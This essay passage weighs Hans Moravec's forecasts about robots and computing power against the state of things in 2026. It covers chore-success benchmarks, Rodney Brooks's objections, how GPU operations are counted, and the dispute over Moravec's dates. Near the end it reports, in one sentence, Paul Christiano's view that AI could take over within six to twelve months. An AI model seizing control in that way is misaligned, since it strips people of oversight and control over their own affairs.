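The table also lists results for other chores. Some are for the July model and come from Google's charts, as reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

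| Task | System | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 100% |
| Sorting car parts on a production line | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Picking things up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 45.7% |
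| Tying a trash bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Folding trousers | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 40% |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher, in simulation | All models tested by Artificial Analysis | 5 dishes in 90 attempts |
| Loading laundry, in simulation | All models tested by Artificial Analysis | 0% |

General-purpose robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, compared with about 24 million robot vacuums. People still do part of the robots' work. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, and said its staff could remotely steer the robot through chores it had not learned.

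No robot meets Moravec's first-generation standard of "almost any simple chore". Taking out the garbage was one of his examples, and in July 2026 one of the best systems tied the bag less than half the time. The best systems can attempt a chore after a spoken request, which makes them far more versatile than the lizard-level machine he described, but he expected that machine to do its fewer tasks well enough to sell.

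### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot reached the home market before Moravec's approach did, argues that useful household robots are much further off than demonstrations suggest. In a mid-2026 blog post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he notes that no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He calls the demonstration videos "humanoid theater", filmed in tidy sets with wide walkways and no people around. He also has not seen a plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van into a house, although Moravec expected robots to deliver packages by 2010.

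In a companion post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that widespread use then takes another twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware. In 1987 he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway, and in 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. If general-purpose robots follow the same schedule, counting from RT-2 in 2023, solid demonstrations would come between 2033 and 2043, with mass use well after that.

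The best reply is that progress has sped up since he wrote. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index and measures each system by its odds of outscoring π0, the best system of October 2024. The leading system's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model completes one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that a year at the recent pace would raise the completion rate to nine in ten, while a year at the older pace would raise it to about a quarter.

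Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models. Researchers Williams interviewed disagree about what the new models mean. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks such models are too slow to react to sudden changes and too big to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller model for when its connection fails.

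Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But he is right about homes as of December 2026. Folding laundry for two hours in an unfamiliar house is real progress and addresses part of his complaint about staged demonstrations, but it doesn't require the robot to climb stairs or squeeze past a sofa. His timetable is easier to doubt, because he based it on earlier technologies that developed without AI models to write the software and build the simulations. Even so, robots also need factories and repairs, which better software alone will not provide.

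### Reasoning came first

Moravec expected the reasoning programs of fourth-generation robots to develop from theorem provers and expert systems. In theorem provers and expert systems, people write down facts and rules, and the computer applies the rules to reach conclusions. Fourth-generation robots would combine the new reasoning programs with the working model of the physical world that third-generation robots already had.

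Today's reasoning models have a different origin. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Reward learning, which Moravec assigned to mouse-level robots, thus helped produce expert-level reasoning.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).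 Theorem-proving software therefore had a part, but it checked the reasoning rather than supplying it. On November 25, Artificial Analysis published the test in which no model could load a washing machine.

This contradicts Moravec's sequence, which put human-level reasoning decades after the first useful household robots. He also thought a robot would need a good simulation of the world before it could form general rules about the world. But a language model can produce his general rule about spilled liquid without having controlled an arm, because people have written about spilled drinks.

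Other parts of Moravec's account hold up well. Reasoning did come from ordinary AI research, as he expected, and the gap between the Riemann proof and the laundry is an extreme case of his paradox. He was also partly right that reasoning would be of little use to a robot without physical understanding. In 2022, SayCan could plan how to clean up a spill, but it needed other software to pick up the rag.

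Moravec did not foresee that reasoning software would help robots gain physical skill. In Playground's index, general-purpose language models now rank first and second at robot control, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, those that write code better usually also control robots better. GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that the model's developers have begun training it for robots as well.

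## His computing forecast checked, and the dispute over his record

Cheap computing power arrived roughly on Moravec's schedule, even though the robots did not. He estimated that the human brain performs 100 trillion operations a second, and he forecast when a machine costing about $1,000 would match it. He expected this in the 2020s in his 1998 paper, in about 2025 in an interview later that year, and in about 2030 when he looked back in 2004. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 today.

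The computers for his first generation of robots were ready on time. A mid-range desktop PC of 2010 had two processor cores, each running at about 3 billion cycles a second. Even at one instruction per cycle, the two cores together reached 6,000 MIPS, more than the 5,000 Moravec had specified in 1999. Each core could complete up to four instructions per cycle, which would just cover the 20,000 MIPS of his 2008 revision. So a shortage of computing power does not explain why nobody was selling a universal robot in 2010.

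### Different ways to count operations

Whether computers have reached 100 trillion operations per second depends on what counts as an operation. A general-purpose processor can carry out a different instruction at every step and choose the next one based on the last result. A graphics card gets its speed by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, so it is fast only on work that divides up that way.

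Performance figures also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, which is enough for much of the multiplication inside a trained neural network but far too coarse for adding up a bill. Chip makers also quote "sparse" figures, which assume that half the numbers in a network are zero and count the multiplications the chip skips.

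The choice of number format can more than double a chip's advertised speed. NVIDIA announced in March 2024 that its robot computer, Jetson Thor, would perform 800 trillion 8-bit operations a second. *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders* reports that the figure had risen to 2,070 trillion by the time the product went on sale, but only for sparse 4-bit arithmetic.

The table uses launch prices, converted to 1999 dollars. The Thor prices are for the developer kit.

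| Type of operation | Machine | Trillion operations a second | Price in 1999 dollars | Compared with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose instructions | 16-core desktop processor, 2024 | About 0.3 | $340 | 1/300 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card, 2025 | 105 | $1,050 | Equal |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Jetson Thor, 2025 | About 8 | $1,800 | 1/12 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, sparse | Jetson Thor, 2025 | 1,035 | $1,800 | 10 times |
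| 4-bit arithmetic, sparse | Jetson Thor, 2025 | 2,070 | $1,800 | 21 times |

Moravec's computing forecast is still far from coming true if only general-purpose instructions count. If 32-bit arithmetic counts, it came true in January 2025, and if 8-bit arithmetic counts, it came true in 2018, when NVIDIA's $999 RTX 2080 Ti card passed 200 trillion operations a second.

The 32-bit count seems the fairest. Detecting edges in an image means repeating one small calculation on a million patches, which suits a graphics card very well. Moravec also counted the work of specialized chips, rating the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS although its general-purpose power was only about a thousand MIPS.

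Even so, the match with Moravec's forecast is imperfect. The RTX 5090 needs the rest of a PC, which brings the total to about 50% more than his $1,000, and many buyers paid more than the list price. The card also draws 575 watts, too much for most mobile robots. Thor runs on 130 watts or less, according to NVIDIA, but it is much slower at 32-bit arithmetic. The price of its developer kit has risen from $3,499 at launch, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*, to $5,499, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*.

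### The right date at the wrong pace

Moravec reported in the late 1990s that computing power was doubling every year and saw no sign of a slowdown, but growth did slow. The research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU price performance* that 32-bit computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics cards in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Moravec's date still held because his schedule of robot generations required a doubling only about every 2.1 years.

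Progress has been faster lately for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling about every 21 months. It measures bit-operations, which account for precision, so a chip does not score higher just by working with smaller numbers. At the rate for the end of 2025, 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second on data-center chips cost about $570, or $300 in 1999 dollars. As Our World in Data cautions about its own chart, such figures describe theoretical peak speeds and leave out electricity and cooling.

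Memory has fallen far behind processing speed. Moravec observed in 1998 that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and he estimated that a brain stores 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes), which fitted the same ratio. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and Thor has 128 gigabytes.

Memory speed is also a limit. Peridio's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor* gives it as 273 gigabytes a second, so Thor needs about half a second to read its whole memory once. A neural network that filled the memory and used all of it at every step could take only about two steps a second, no matter how fast the chip did arithmetic.

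### Is 100 trillion enough for a mind?

The price of computing was bound to reach any target eventually, so this success does not show that Moravec chose the right target. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed, including scaling up from the retina. An estimate based on how neurons signal to each other gave 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

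Moravec's 10^14 falls toward the low end of the first range. This supports his estimate only mildly, because the range spans a factor of 10,000. At Epoch's rate for machine-learning cards, the affordable computer comes about seven years later than it would at 10^14 if the correct figure is 10^15, and about 20 years later if it is 10^17.

Today's robots are a more direct test of his forecast, and they support it less well. By the 32-bit count, Thor performs about 8 million MIPS, more than Moravec allotted to a monkey-level robot. Its ordinary processor cores alone perform roughly 100,000 MIPS, his figure for a mouse. Yet no robot can reliably do the chores he expected of a lizard-level robot. Moravec's own condition for being wrong was that robots with the computing power of a whole brain would still lack some skill. By the 8-bit count, some robots now have that much power, but their programs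 are still improving quickly, so it is too early to say that they have met the condition.

### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's estimate covers the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. Training one takes far more computation. The largest AI training runs passed 10^26 operations in 2025, and a computer doing 10^14 operations a second would need about 30,000 years to do that many.

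Moravec did foresee part of this. He wrote in 1998 that people can copy what one robot has learned into any number of others, whereas every animal has to learn for itself. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would work through large sets of training examples and produce finished programs for the robots. Developers of vision-language-action models use this approach.

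However, the ratio has grown well beyond 1,000. About 260 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center chips have 1,000 times the 8-bit speed of one Jetson Thor. xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, which makes the ratio nearly 400,000. Training a robot's movements takes far fewer chips, but developers usually start from a language model already trained on a large cluster.

Moravec's economic argument has held up less well. He expected supercomputers to match the power of a brain within a decade, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when real humans cost so little, so AI would have to wait until a $1,000 computer was that powerful. His own point about copying weakens this argument, because a single expensive training run can serve millions of customers. AI companies now spend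 billions of dollars on computing, and they developed the best reasoning software in their data centers.

### Did he predict human-level AI for 2010?

The best-known criticism of Moravec's record comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is partly an imaginary dialogue in which a Moravec of 1988 announces that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that one cannot predict when AI will arrive from the brain's computing power, because an AI may use computing power in a completely different way, and how much it needs depends on how well its makers understand what they are doing.

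Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method for training language models from human feedback, replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread *Mind Children* (1988). The book supports Christiano. In it, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. He calculated that, if computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have this much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The section is headed "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which means 2028. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the book's opening sentence, in which Moravec says he believes robots with human intelligence will be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

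So Moravec predicted a sufficiently powerful supercomputer for 2010. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks Moravec should have expected human-level AI as soon as such a machine existed. But Moravec had a reason to reject that inference from his premises, because he thought progress depended on the computers that ordinary researchers could get.

The wrong date has spread anyway. Scott Alexander (2022) repeated it in *Biological anchors* when he summarized Yudkowsky's essay, though he added that Moravec had got the processing power almost exactly right. AGIRecord, an online list of failed AI predictions, credits the book with a first-person sentence forecasting "humanlike abilities by around 2010". It gives no page number, and the sentence contradicts both the book's opening and its section heading, so the quotation is best treated as spurious unless someone finds it in the book.

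The 1988 hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had combined 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that did over 10 trillion operations a second. In 2017, NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card reached 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost $699.

A better target for Yudkowsky would have been the same book's prediction of a general-purpose household robot within ten years. In the preface to his next book, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec admitted this was the "one big exception" to a good set of short-term forecasts. He had hoped the simple security, cleaning and transport robots of 1988 would lead to better ones, but customers did not want them and the companies failed. "But, this time for sure!" he added, and promised universal robots by 2010.

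He had also given much earlier dates for human-level machines in the 1970s, although they depended on someone paying for a huge project.

| Written | Brain estimate, operations a second | Machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, costing billions of dollars | Ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
| Around 1980 | Not given | A supercomputer costing millions | About 20 years |
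| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer, then a $1,000 PC | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 PC | 2025 to 2030 |

### Always forty years away

In the bookseller Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and still were, and asked whether they would turn out like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years off.

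Moravec joked that fusion now seemed only ten years away. He then argued that machine intelligence differs from fusion because every human brain is proof that a few kilograms of matter can be intelligent, while nobody has seen small-scale controlled fusion in nature. He said he had raised his estimate of the computing power required and cut the acceptable price of a robot's computer from $10,000 to $1,000. (He remembered the 1988 forecast as using $10,000, though the book also has the $1,000 figure.) Computers had improved so quickly that the hardware was still expected earlier, in about 2025 instead of 2030. The delay came from allowing a "rather leisurely" ten years for each generation of robots. He thought "vigorous young developers" might finish in less than thirty years, or before 2028.

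This answer is good for computers but less convincing for robots, because his date for human-level machines had indeed slipped by about ten years in a decade. After that he stayed close to 2040, apart from the 2053 date in one of his 2003 articles. In 2011 he still expected full intelligence in about thirty years, or around 2041, whereas a forecast that was always forty years away would have moved to 2051.

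### Verdicts in 2026

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks events have proved Moravec right. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions drafted with AI models, refers to Moravec's "vindication" and calls his forecast of 10 trillion operations for about $1,000 by the 2030s "remarkably accurate", but graphics cards reached that level more than a decade early. The list links this "1988 prediction" to the 1998 paper, which gives a figure ten times higher.

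Gwern is more convincing in saying that hardly anyone believed Moravec when he claimed that computing power would turn into intelligence. Moravec's doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s, which ran at about 1 MIPS, were already fast enough and that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. Researchers have found important new methods since then, but these work only with vastly more computing power, so Moravec was clearly right that those computers were too slow.

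Gwern poses a more serious challenge to Moravec by asking whether language models, which reason well without a body, refute the idea that human-level intelligence has to grow out of physical skills. The models show at least that reasoning can develop without those skills.

Moravec gave his own view in an April 2026 interview, his first in many years, which New York magazine published in July as "Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?" According to Huxiu's Chinese account, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he said AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer. He also said that his current robot vacuum, a Roborock, was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

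Moravec conceded that he had made one large mistake in expecting programmers to build advanced AI from modules, each written for a particular ability and able to permit or forbid particular behavior. Neural networks instead develop their own structure from data. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on them down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take them seriously because they seemed to copy a structure that nobody understood. He was astonished when ChatGPT could pass for human in conversation. The mistake also affects his hopes for the future, because he had assumed that people would write the machines' motives line by line.

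Moravec judges his younger self a little too harshly. In the 1998 paper, he wrote that learning programs already set large numbers of parameters better than "overburdened programmers" could, and that learning would matter more as computers improved. One of his examples was Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognizer that had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. He foresaw that programs would learn most of their content, but he still expected people to design the framework.

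### 2040 and current forecasts

In 1999, predicting human-level machines by 2040 seemed wild, but many forecasters now expect human-level reasoning much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

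Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November 2026. The estimate is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows how poorly their model had predicted the near future.

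*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who defended Moravec's dates against Yudkowsky, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also finds many skeptics.

If the early forecasts are right, Moravec was at least ten years too late on reasoning. He suspected as much, writing in the 1998 preface that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". But the forecasts cover somewhat different abilities. Lifland and colleagues describe their expert-level AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which it could do from a data center, whereas Moravec's 2040 machine also has to move around freely and use its hands.
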